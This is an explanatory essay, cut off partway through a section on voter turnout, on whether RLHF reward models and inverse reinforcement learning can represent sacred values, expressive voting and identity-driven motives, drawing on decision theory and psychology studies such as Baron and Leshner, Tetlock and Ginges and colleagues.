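# Can preference learning capture expressive, identity-driven and sacred-value motivations?

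## What preference learning assumes about people

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's choices, comparisons or behaviour to infer what they want. The data may be a person's judgement of which of two answers is better, or a record of what she did over a week. These methods usually produce a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or response a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Developers of language models use them to train their systems on human judgement, and roboticists use them to teach machines tasks that are hard to specify by hand. Most of this work models the person as someone who tries to get a high number and sometimes makes mistakes.

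Some ordinary motives fit that picture badly, or seem to.

A company offers a landowner money to cut down an old forest. He refuses, and when the company doubles its offer, he says no amount would be enough. This attitude is common. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia, and 58% said that cutting all the trees in an old-growth forest was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits.

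A voter supports a new tax that will cost her $500 a year and pay for help to the poor. She could give $500 to the same cause on her own, but she does not.

An engineer turns down a well-paid job at a tobacco firm because "people like me don't do that". He does not expect his refusal to reduce smoking, since the firm will hire somebody else.

The landowner has a protected value, one that its holder says must not be traded for any benefit. Baron and Leshner describe this in economic terms as an infinite rate of substitution between one good and another. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) had proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences, so the landowner may be ruling out felling the forest himself more than the forest's disappearance. Research on conflict and taboo uses the near-synonym "sacred value". Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues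 quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's definition, in which a moral community treats a value as having "infinite and transcendental significance". The emphasis differs slightly from Baron's, which is on the individual who refuses the trade.

The voter may have an expressive motive, a reason to do an act for what it says or affirms, whatever it brings about. Brennan and Hamlin (1998), in *Expressive voting and electoral equilibrium*, compare this kind of voting to cheering at a football match. Sobel and Wagner (2004), in *Expressive Voting and Government Redistribution*, explain that it costs little because a voter who is unlikely to sway the result is also unlikely to raise her own taxes by voting for higher ones. But she may instead want the poor to have the money and be willing to pay her share if others pay theirs, which a tax, unlike a gift, would require them to do.

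The engineer's motive is identity-driven, meaning that it is a reason to act as a certain kind of person, or a member of a certain group, would act. Writers on politics often call this "expressive" too. *Expressive Partisanship* (2015) uses social identity theory to build what it calls the expressive model of party loyalty, and reports four studies in which a scale of partisan identity explained involvement in campaigns better than an instrumental account did. Hamlin and Jennings, in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, concede that no clear definition of expressive behaviour is widely accepted. Still, either motive can occur without the other. The engineer might refuse the job in private and tell nobody, and a voter might cheer for a cause that has nothing to do with who she thinks she is.

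### Four axioms and one number

The idea that a single number can represent everything a person wants has a well-known justification. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms, chooses as if she were maximising the average of one numerical utility. A lottery here is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists the axioms and discusses the doubts about each.

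Completeness holds when a person can compare any two options. Offered a week in Rome or a week in Oslo, she prefers one of them or finds them equally good. This is easy to accept for holidays and harder for unlike goods, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Completeness holds automatically if "preference" means only what a person picks, because she has to pick something. But if it means a judgement that one thing is better than another, she may have no such judgement.

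Transitivity means that if a person likes coffee at least as much as water, and tea at least as much as coffee, then she likes tea at least as much as water. The usual defence of this assumption is the "money pump". Suppose she has the first two preferences but strictly prefers water to tea. She will swap her water for coffee, swap the coffee for tea, and then pay a penny to get the water back. She now has what she started with, less a penny, and the trades can be repeated.

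The independence axiom says that if two gambles share a part, that part should make no difference to which one a person prefers. If she likes apple pie at least as much as cherry pie, then a coin toss for apple pie or nothing is at least as good to her as a coin toss for cherry pie or nothing. People often break this axiom, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. Suppose one ticket is drawn from 100. Many people choose a certain $2,400 over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of them also choose a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets over one that pays $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. If u is utility and we cancel what each pair has in common, the first choice requires that 0.34 × u($2,400) be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires that it be smaller, so no assignment of utilities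 to sums of money fits both choices.

The continuity axiom says that, given a worst, a middling and a best outcome, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good as getting the middling one for sure. It follows that any gain can outweigh a small enough chance of even a terrible outcome. Many people say they would take no risk of death for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. The landowner would break this axiom if he refused the money even at a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the trees.

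When all four axioms hold, each outcome has a utility, and the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of those utilities weighted by probability. The utilities are unique up to scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, and who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. The lottery gives the spacing between the numbers its meaning. If a person ranks only certain outcomes, and there are finitely many of them, completeness and transitivity are enough to give each outcome a score, but the scores represent only the order, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

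Under the theorem, each person's utility scale and zero point are arbitrary, so utilities alone do not allow comparisons between people. This is a problem for anyone who pools many people's judgements. The theorem also does not restrict what an outcome may contain, so "the forest is gone" and "the forest is gone and I sold it" can be two outcomes with different utilities. Much of the dispute over expressive and identity-driven motives is about whether, and how often, to include a person's own role in the outcome in this way.

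### From comparisons to a reward model

The best-known use of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI credited when it announced ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third. By 2026 leading models go through many more rounds of training, but RLHF is still the part of the process that deals with what people prefer.

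Suppose the engineer asks a language model whether to take the tobacco job, and the model writes two responses. Response A asks whether he could live with the work. Response B compares the salaries and recommends that he accept. A rater, someone who compares or scores outputs for pay or on request, reads both and picks one.

To turn picks into numbers the learner needs a rule that connects the two, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

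P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and P is the chance that the rater prefers A. P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. If the rewards are equal, P is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, P is 73%, and it rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match raters' choices. Suppose it gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, which means it predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. That is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and training changes the rewards to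 lower the average penalty. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the gap between the two rewards settles very close to 1. If all 100 choose A, there is no best gap, because widening it always lowers the penalty a little more. In practice, the gap stops growing because the reward model also has to fit many other comparisons, and Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

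In the last step, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model optimised heavily for reward can produce text that scores highly but is useful to nobody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the formula for the best compromise between raising the score and staying close to the starting model. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score and λ is the weight on the penalty.

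Suppose the starting model gives only responses A and B, equally often, and A scores 1 point higher. With the penalty weight λ at 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. With λ at 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with λ at 0.1 more than 99.9%. A small λ can therefore turn a real division of opinion among raters into a model that almost never gives the minority's answer. With no penalty, the optimum is to give the top-scoring response every time, an outcome that Raheja and Pochhi discuss under the name "preference collapse".

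Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They are simpler to run, but most still use the Bradley-Terry formula and its assumption about how people choose.

### From behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns from what people do rather than from their judgements of paired options. The idea comes from control theory in the 1960s, where engineers asked which objective would make an observed course of action the best one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines IRL as extracting a reward function from observed behaviour, and gives the standard warning that many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

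Inferring what people want from what they do requires an account of how wants produce actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this account the behavioural model. It is also called the planner, the part of a model of a person that turns a reward function into behaviour, biases included. The simplest planner always takes the best action, which is often unrealistic because people make mistakes and have limited information and time to think. Most IRL algorithms assume either this perfect planner, Boltzmann rationality, or a variant of Boltzmann rationality that favours plans in which a mistake does little harm.

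Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the usual form:

P(action a in situation s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The parameter β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

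Suppose that ten tobacco firms approach the engineer and he turns down nine. The odds of refusal are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in value between refusing and accepting equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The estimated difference is therefore 2.2 units if the learner fixes β at 1, and 1.1 units if it fixes β at 2. If the learner's reward function includes only salary, so that accepting always has the higher value, the closest fit is a β of zero, which treats the engineer's choices as random even though he has firm convictions. This mismatch between how people choose and how the learner assumes they choose is called misspecification.

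Comparisons fit the same scheme. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a comparison as a Boltzmann choice between two options, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula when β is 1. Reward modelling and the common forms of IRL therefore share one theory of the person, in which every option has a numerical value and choices follow those values with some noise. The same paper finds that a noisy chooser with a well-fitted β is a fair approximation to many known systematic biases, and that the damaging error is to set β too high, which treats people as more reliable than they are. But a bias is a faulty way of pursuing something the learner assigns a value to. The engineer's refusals are not faults, and fitting β more carefully will not add his reason to a reward function that has no term for it.

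### What the comparisons leave untested

Lambert traces the justification for building reward functions to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, but notes that RLHF strains several of its assumptions. The data used to fit a Bradley-Terry model can hardly confirm those assumptions. A rater who must pick one of two texts satisfies completeness even if she has no view. Transitivity can at least be checked, and Raheja and Pochhi report that human comparisons are sometimes cyclic because different attributes decide different pairs. Independence and continuity concern gambles, but the rater sees only pairs of fixed responses. Someone who would accept no risk to a forest at any price and someone who would accept a small risk for a large sum could therefore make the same choice on every pair.

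The Bradley-Terry model needs a score, or reward, for each option. These scores do more than rank the options, because the gap between two scores determines how often raters are predicted to choose one option over the other. The gaps are therefore inferred from how consistently raters choose, whereas the gaps in a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function are inferred from the risks a person will accept. The two may not match. For example, raters may all prefer a trivial improvement in wording but split evenly over a question that matters a great deal to all of them.

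Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the spacing between scores is unimportant because a reward model need only rank responses correctly. That is clearly right when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several candidates. It is less clearly right for the reinforcement learning step, which maximises the average reward over everything the model might write, because averages depend on spacing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with two gambles. An even chance of scores 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats an even chance of 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the 5 is relabelled as a 10, the order of the four scores stays the same, but the second gamble now wins with an average of 5. The training step thus treats the reward as an expected utility, although the raters' comparisons contain no evidence about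 gambles.

### Three separate questions

Three objections to preference learning for motives like these are easily confused. The first is about representation, or whether any reward function of the kind in use could produce the choices that the motive produces. The second is about identification, or whether the available data could reveal this motive and rule out others that would produce the same data. The third is about action, or whether a learner should serve a motive even if it represents the motive correctly and has good evidence for it.

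The voter shows how the answers can differ. A learner can easily represent her with a reward for the act of voting yes. Her motive is hard to identify, because a neighbour who wants the poor to have the money, and will pay if others do, casts the same ballot. Even if a learner with access to her bank account had somehow established that her vote was expressive, it could not infer from its data whether it should now send $500 to a charity on her behalf.

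The landowner presents different difficulties. He states his motive, so there is less to detect, but one finite number per outcome probably cannot represent a refusal at any price. His actions may also not match his words. Baron and Leshner assume that people who endorse protected values sometimes violate them in practice, but they argue that the values are still relevant to policy, because people may want public decisions to follow the values they hold on reflection. An IRL system that learned from such a person's conduct would infer a price, while a reward model that learned from his considered judgments might find none. More data of either sort would make each estimate more precise but would not show which one a learner should follow. Lambert connects this gap to the philosopher David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is".

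## How protected and sacred values work in choice

Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* implies that the landowner is following a rule about his own acts. Philosophers call such rules deontological, meaning that they treat some acts as wrong in themselves, even when the results would be good. If he is following such a rule, it should affect what he says and chooses in several ways, and psychologists have looked for these effects since the 1990s.

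### Rules about one's own acts

A protected or sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for other benefits. Researchers usually detect it with a single question. They describe an act, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and ask whether it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough or unacceptable no matter how great they are. People who choose the second answer are counted as holding a protected value for fish species. The question therefore measures what people say about trades in general, before anyone has offered them one.

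Another sign of a protected value is quantity insensitivity. If the landowner's rule is "do not destroy forests", he breaks it whether he fells one wood or ten. Someone who cared only about how much forest was left would think felling ten woods was ten times as bad as felling one, or at least much worse. *What's bad is easy* gives the starker example of a person for whom one abortion is as bad as 100.

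Protected values should also be agent-relative, meaning that it matters who performs the act. Baron and Leshner illustrate this with shares in a company that destroys forests. People with a protected value for forests say they should not buy the shares, even if buying them would not move the price or change what anyone else does to the forests. The engineer who turns down the tobacco job, knowing that the firm will hire somebody else, reasons in the same way.

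The last main mark is omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. For example, a rule against destroying forests forbids cutting down one small wood to save three large ones, but it doesn't forbid letting the three disappear.

Baron and Spranca also expected people to treat these values as moral obligations, to get angry at the thought of trading them, and to deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade was needed. In the five studies reported in *Protected Values*, each predicted property was associated with refusal to trade.

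In *Protected Values in Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States*, Lim and Baron tested whether the pattern was unique to Americans. In 1996 they gave students in the three countries a list of 20 actions, from logging untouched forests to spending more on a son's education than a daughter's. In about 55% of their answers, students rejected the action under any circumstances, and the proportion did not differ significantly between countries. The table shows the share of students who agreed with various statements about an action, broken down by their own view of the action.

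| Statement about the action | Not opposed | Opposed unless benefits are great enough | Opposed under any circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad if only a few people do it | 43% | 42% | 14% |
| Worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| Wrong to invest in anyone who does it | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| People have a duty to try to stop it | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| Its defenders are just looking after themselves | 60% | 60% | 85% |

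The most informative result is in the second row, where people who held a protected value were the least likely to say that doubling the number of offenders made things worse. If a protected value were only a very strong objection, they should have been the most likely to say so. Still, more than a third of them did, so quantity insensitivity is a tendency of these values, not a strict property.

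Posturing does not seem to explain the answers either. Half of the absolute objectors thought it was acceptable to exaggerate one's opposition in public, compared with 43% of the others, and for nine of the 20 actions the absolute objectors were less likely than the others to think so.

### The dam question

People can agree with a general statement without giving anything up. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) asked people to make decisions instead. In one scenario, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the change in water level would wipe out 2 species downstream. Ritov and Baron asked participants whether they would open the dam, and what was the largest number of downstream species they would be willing to lose and still open it.

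Dividing the second answer by 20 gives a threshold index between zero and one. A person who wants as many species as possible to survive should open the dam for any loss of up to 19 species, which gives an index of 0.95. A person who will not cause even one extinction has an index of zero, and 20 species go extinct because he refuses.

In all three of Ritov and Baron's experiments, people with protected values showed more omission bias. The link between having protected values and ignoring the number of harmful acts was weak, and Ritov and Baron tested for it in only two of the experiments. When Baron and Leshner repeated the exercise with eight such questions, the correlation between holding the relevant protected value and the threshold averaged −0.18 per question, and was −0.35 when they compared people's averages over all eight. (A correlation of −1 is a perfect inverse relation, and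 zero is none.) So the effect exists, but knowing that someone has a protected value gives only a rough idea of what they will do about the dam.

It may also depend on how the experimenter asks. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 undergraduates three of Ritov and Baron's scenarios: the dam, a food convoy in a famine, and a swap of forest land with a logging company. Half of the students got the original format, and the other half got a series of yes-or-no questions, a format adapted from an earlier study of vaccination. In the dam scenario, for example, students in the second group said whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species downstream. Each student's score was the highest loss they accepted, as a share of the 20 species at risk.

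In the original format, students who protected more of the three values had lower thresholds (r = −0.57). The relation reversed in the series format, where students who protected more of the values accepted higher losses (r = 0.38). As a group, these students looked the most indifferent to consequences in the original format and the most attentive to them in the series format.

Bartels and Medin think the formats direct attention differently. With the original format, people ask whether they should act at all, so they focus on the difference between causing no harm and causing some. With a list of rising numbers, people are more likely to assume that a trade is expected and to weigh it. Bartels and Medin borrow an analogy from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: an owner may be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price, but once she has decided to sell, she may feel obliged, out of respect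 for it, to get the best price she can.

Bartels and Medin acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and the experiment was small, with about 37 students per format. The famine scenario showed no reliable difference in either format. The score is also hard to interpret because, as Baron pointed out, a student who says yes to all five questions, or no to all five, may simply prefer to act or not to act and be ignoring the numbers. If many of the high scores came from students who said yes throughout, the series format shows that holders of protected values were more willing to act, rather than more sensitive to quantity.

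Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, also found that people with protected values preferred action, and that these values were more often associated with a felt duty to act than with a prohibition on acting. A landowner whose rule is "do not fell forests" would not clear a firebreak through his own trees, even to stop a fire from spreading to the neighbouring valley. If his rule were "protect forests", he would clear it. He could refuse to sell under either rule, so asking whether he would ever sell does not tell us which one he has.

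Tanner and Medin also found that question format does not affect everyone equally. People with strong protected values gave the same answers when the experimenters reworded the options, while people with few such values were easily swayed. The values made choices steadier, at least in that respect.

### Second thoughts

Baron and Leshner suspected that people make many absolute claims without thinking very hard. People agree that all apples are red until they remember the green ones. Similarly, someone who says that no benefit could justify cutting down a rainforest may not have considered a cure for malaria.

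In interviews with 50 students about 13 different acts, 57% of the answers were absolute, meaning that no benefit could make the act acceptable. The interviewer then asked the students to try to think of a benefit that would. They succeeded for about half of their absolute claims, and for 69% of those about felling an old-growth forest. Yet they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute claims, so many students evidently kept saying there were no exceptions after describing one.

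A later experiment with 63 people found a larger effect. Some of them had to look for exceptions to half of the items. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items but barely changed on the others (46% to 47%), so the effect did not carry over to values they had not been asked to question. More than half of the exceptions involved trade-offs within one kind of good, such as sacrificing one species to save several, and about a third involved trade-offs between different kinds, such as species against human lives.

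Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", but "weakly held" overstates what these two experiments show. People kept about nine in ten of their absolute claims in the interviews, and two in three in the later questionnaire. Some may have withdrawn claims out of politeness, since asking people to think again hints at the answer the researcher hopes for. When Baron and Leshner gave another 50 people more answer options, including "unacceptable as a general rule, but with exceptions", 38% of the answers were still that the person could imagine no acceptable case.

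The evidence is stronger when the harm becomes less likely. In one experiment, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species. Some respondents said that, for a given harm, the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm at all, or not even then. In those cases, they still approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only about 8% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. Where people had no protected value at stake, the figures were 86% and 34%.

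Another experiment varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Fifty-two people considered ten issues, such as racial discrimination and the loss of an unrecorded language, with between 1 and 125 occurrences at stake. Holders of protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. Acceptance fell as the number of occurrences grew, about as steeply for protected values as for ordinary ones. People who say in general that quantity is irrelevant do respond to it when they are shown specific numbers.

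Some people may treat a one-in-ten-million chance as zero, so that approving the wheat is no concession, which would explain part of this. Baron and Leshner raise this possibility, but they also point out that a policy applies repeatedly, so a small risk each time becomes near-certain harm somewhere. Rounding small probabilities down to zero also does not explain why the number of occurrences made a difference.

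Clashes between protected values trouble people less than one might expect. In a separate experiment, Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being a president who had to cut one or both of two government programmes. When people regarded both programmes as protected, they still chose one, or trimmed both, about as often as they did with ordinary programmes. In 66% of those cases they saw nothing immoral in sacrificing either. But they more often doubted that the problem was real, saying in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided, against 12% for ordinary programmes.

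### Trades that give offence

Baron and his colleagues treat the refusal to trade as the central fact about these values. Tetlock has been more interested in what happens when somebody proposes a trade. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observe that people are offended even to be asked how much money their children or their loyalty to their country are worth.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, distinguish taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against money or another everyday good, from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other. They argue that part of being a parent or a friend is not putting a price on the relationship, so even making the comparison damages it. They expected people to respond to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and moral cleansing. Moral outrage combines anger, harsh judgements of the offender's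 character and a wish to see the offender punished. In moral cleansing, people who have merely thought about a forbidden trade act to reaffirm their loyalty to the value.

To test this, they asked 228 people to judge Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose between two sick boys. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he agonised over it.

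On a seven-point scale, outrage at Robert was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and kept the money. People also disapproved of hesitation when he did the right thing. Outrage was 1.51 if he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 if he did so after long thought. When he had to choose between the two boys, deliberation had the opposite effect, and outrage averaged 4.37 for a quick decision and 3.18 for a slow one.

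The participants also rated their willingness to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, averaging 4.88 out of seven after the taboo story and 4.06 after the tragic one. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as moral cleansing, though they acknowledge that a story about a boy who needs an expensive liver might make organ donation seem more urgent.

An earlier experiment in the same paper had a similar result with a different cause. Its participants came from student political groups. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights after reading a list of taboo trades, such as buying votes or body organs. Their willingness averaged about 4.4 out of seven when they were asked before reading the list, and about 5.6 when they were asked afterwards. Libertarians, who thought such markets were a good idea, showed hardly any outrage, and their willingness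 to campaign did not change. What people consider taboo therefore depends on the community they belong to.

Given these findings, people have a reason to refuse quickly and in absolute terms, whatever they might accept after reflection. Someone who pauses to consider a price looks bad to others and may think badly of himself. Tetlock and colleagues describe a community's stand on a sacred value as an expressed preference, and note that people's actual choices may not live up to it. When the landowner says "no amount would be enough", he is describing what he would choose and also showing others what sort of man he is.

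### Money and apologies in a real conflict

Students who refuse to sacrifice fish in a hypothetical choice have little to lose. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people living amid the Israeli–Palestinian conflict: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

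All of them opposed the compromises the researchers described. Some were also absolutists, who rejected the compromise however great the benefit to their own people. Among settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel. Among students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes. Roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

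Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, picked at random. In one experiment with settlers the versions were as follows:

- The basic deal created two states. Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and would not have to take in any refugees.
- The deal with an incentive added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years.
- The deal with a symbolic concession left out the money. Instead, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

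Since no refugees would enter Israel under any version, the symbolic concession gave settlers almost nothing material.

Participants who opposed the compromise but were not absolutists reacted to the incentive as an economist would expect, becoming less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. Among absolutists, the incentive increased both anger and support for violence. A nonmonetary incentive offered to settlers, a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war, also backfired.

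The symbolic concession lowered hostility among the absolutists. The odds that a Palestinian student would respond with intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by about three quarters.

The backfire is hard to explain by assuming that these people place infinite value on the land. If land outranked money, an absolutist would reject both the basic deal and the richer one, but would have no reason to find the richer one worse. Tetlock's account explains the backfire better because it treats the offer of payment as an offence in itself. It also fits the effect of the symbolic concession, in which the other side gives up something sacred and no one is offered money. Ginges and colleagues found that the concession did not seem to raise confidence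 that the deal would work, so its effect probably didn't come from making peace look more likely.

These were attitudes to imaginary deals, so nobody had to accept or reject a real one, and for some questions people predicted how far their own group would support violence. Most statistical tests were one-tailed, which means they checked for an effect only in the predicted direction. This makes the usual threshold easier to pass. Even so, the drop in settlers' support for violence after a symbolic concession did not clearly pass it, with a p-value of about 0.06.

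Six later papers cited in *Religion, group threat and sacred values* also report the backfire effect, but at least four of them share an author with the original 2007 paper. There seems to be no registered replication, in which researchers commit to a design and an analysis before they collect the data, of either the backfire effect or Tetlock's taboo effects. The size of both effects should be treated as uncertain until someone runs one.

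### What brain scans add

If people with sacred values follow rules instead of calculating, brain scans might show it. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, recruited 43 adults and scanned 32 of them. The participants first read statements one at a time, ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". Then they saw each statement next to its opposite and chose the one that was true of them.

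After the scan, participants took part in a surprise auction. For each of their 62 choices, they could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite, or keep the item out of the auction. If they named a price, a dice roll decided whether they sold and for how much. Berns and colleagues classed a value as sacred for a participant who kept it out of the auction.

People put about 59% of their answers up for sale on average, ranging from 8% to 100% per person. Six to fourteen months later, those who filled in a follow-up survey made the same choice for 96% of the values they had kept out of the auction. They said they had decided based on right and wrong for 73% of the sacred values and 28% of the others.

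The scans showed more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex when people read statements they would later refuse to sell. Earlier studies had linked the first area to moral judgement and the second to retrieving rules. When people read statements they would later put a price on, the scans showed more activity in parts of the parietal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to weighing costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules.

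This result is more informative than another survey because the participants read the statements before they knew that money was involved, so they could not have been trying to look principled for the auction. The scan therefore supports the claim that people respond differently to these values from the start.

The brain activity Berns and colleagues observed does not establish that people were retrieving rules, because the same regions also do other things. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex has long been associated with language, and the temporoparietal junction with working out what other people believe. The study did rule out some rival explanations, such as the length of the statements and whether the law covered them. But the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, two of the regions most likely to track value, showed no significant difference in either direction, which is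 weak evidence about whether people were calculating.

The auction cannot show that the values had no price, either. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that signing the document committed nobody to anything, and that $100 may have been too little for some answers. The stakes were lower still, because the payment was averaged over all 62 items, so selling one more answer could add at most about $1.60. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because asking prices became rarer towards $100. But that pattern comes only from people who named a price, and is weak evidence of what the others would have done for $100,000.

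A later scanning study gives partial support. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, studied 30 men in Barcelona who supported the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Areas associated with weighing costs, including the parietal cortex, were less active for sacred values than for others, which fits the earlier result. The inferior frontal gyrus was also less active, although it overlaps with the ventrolateral area where Berns and colleagues had found more activity. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to read much into any one region. The men's ratings for sacred values averaged 6.59 out of seven, so the lower activity in cost-weighing areas might partly reflect how easy the question was, although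 the analysis did allow for response times. The study had no comparison group of men without radical views because it was designed to compare values within the same people.

### When refusal is not on the menu

Many people also describe political principles as beyond price. *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, published in December 2025, tested how firmly Americans hold to democratic norms. Erik Nisbet and Chloe Mortenson of Northwestern University showed more than 600 US residents pairs of hypothetical countries and asked which they would prefer to live in. The countries differed in rule of law, political equality, freedom of expression and economic well-being. For instance, one might have courts that treated everyone equally, and another might have courts that favoured people like the respondent.

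Respondents generally preferred the democratic option, but their support for all three political principles fell markedly when the country on offer would leave them economically insecure. Northwestern University's *Pocketbook realities reshape Americans' commitment to democratic ideals* adds that people who professed strong support for democracy were often willing to give up its principles when they faced economic disadvantage, and that economic conditions had more influence than ideology.

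The experiment shows that professed support for democracy is a poor guide to what many people choose when supporting it means giving up something else they want. It does not show that democratic principles were never sacred to them, because respondents had to choose one of the two countries, and a person who thought the trade itself illegitimate had no way to decline it. Results of this kind are also usually averages, which can hide a minority who would refuse the trade. If a fifth of the respondents would never trade free speech for money and the rest would do so readily, average support would still drop sharply.

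The same caution applies in the other direction to Baron and Spranca's question. It lets people refuse without giving anything up, so they appear more absolute than they do in choices with small risks or rising numbers. Still, the refusals are hard to dismiss as careless talk. They recur in three countries, most survive a direct challenge, and an offer of money can harden them among people in a real conflict. The evidence supports a real disposition to refuse certain trades, but its strictness depends on how the question is asked. The landowner could honestly tell an interviewer that he would never let the forest go, and the next day approve a road with a one-in-ten-million risk of burning it down.

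## Voting to express support rather than to change the result

People with protected values compromise on them when the chance of harm is small enough. In voting, a very small chance of changing the result may have the opposite effect, because a citizen can use her ballot to support a principle that she would abandon if the decision were hers alone.

### The puzzle of turnout

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the pivot probability (the chance that one vote decides the result) for the 2008 US presidential election. A vote can decide that election only if the winner needs the voter's state and the state is otherwise tied. They estimated the chance of each from polls taken shortly before the election and multiplied the two. The average was 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote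 was most likely to matter, it was about 1 in 10 million.

If a voter values the right candidate's victory at $1,000, a 1-in-60-million chance of bringing it about is worth less than two thousandths of a cent, which is less than the trip to the polling station costs. The economists Anthony Downs and Gordon Tullock concluded that a rational, self-interested citizen stays at home. Yet more than 100 million Americans voted in 2008.

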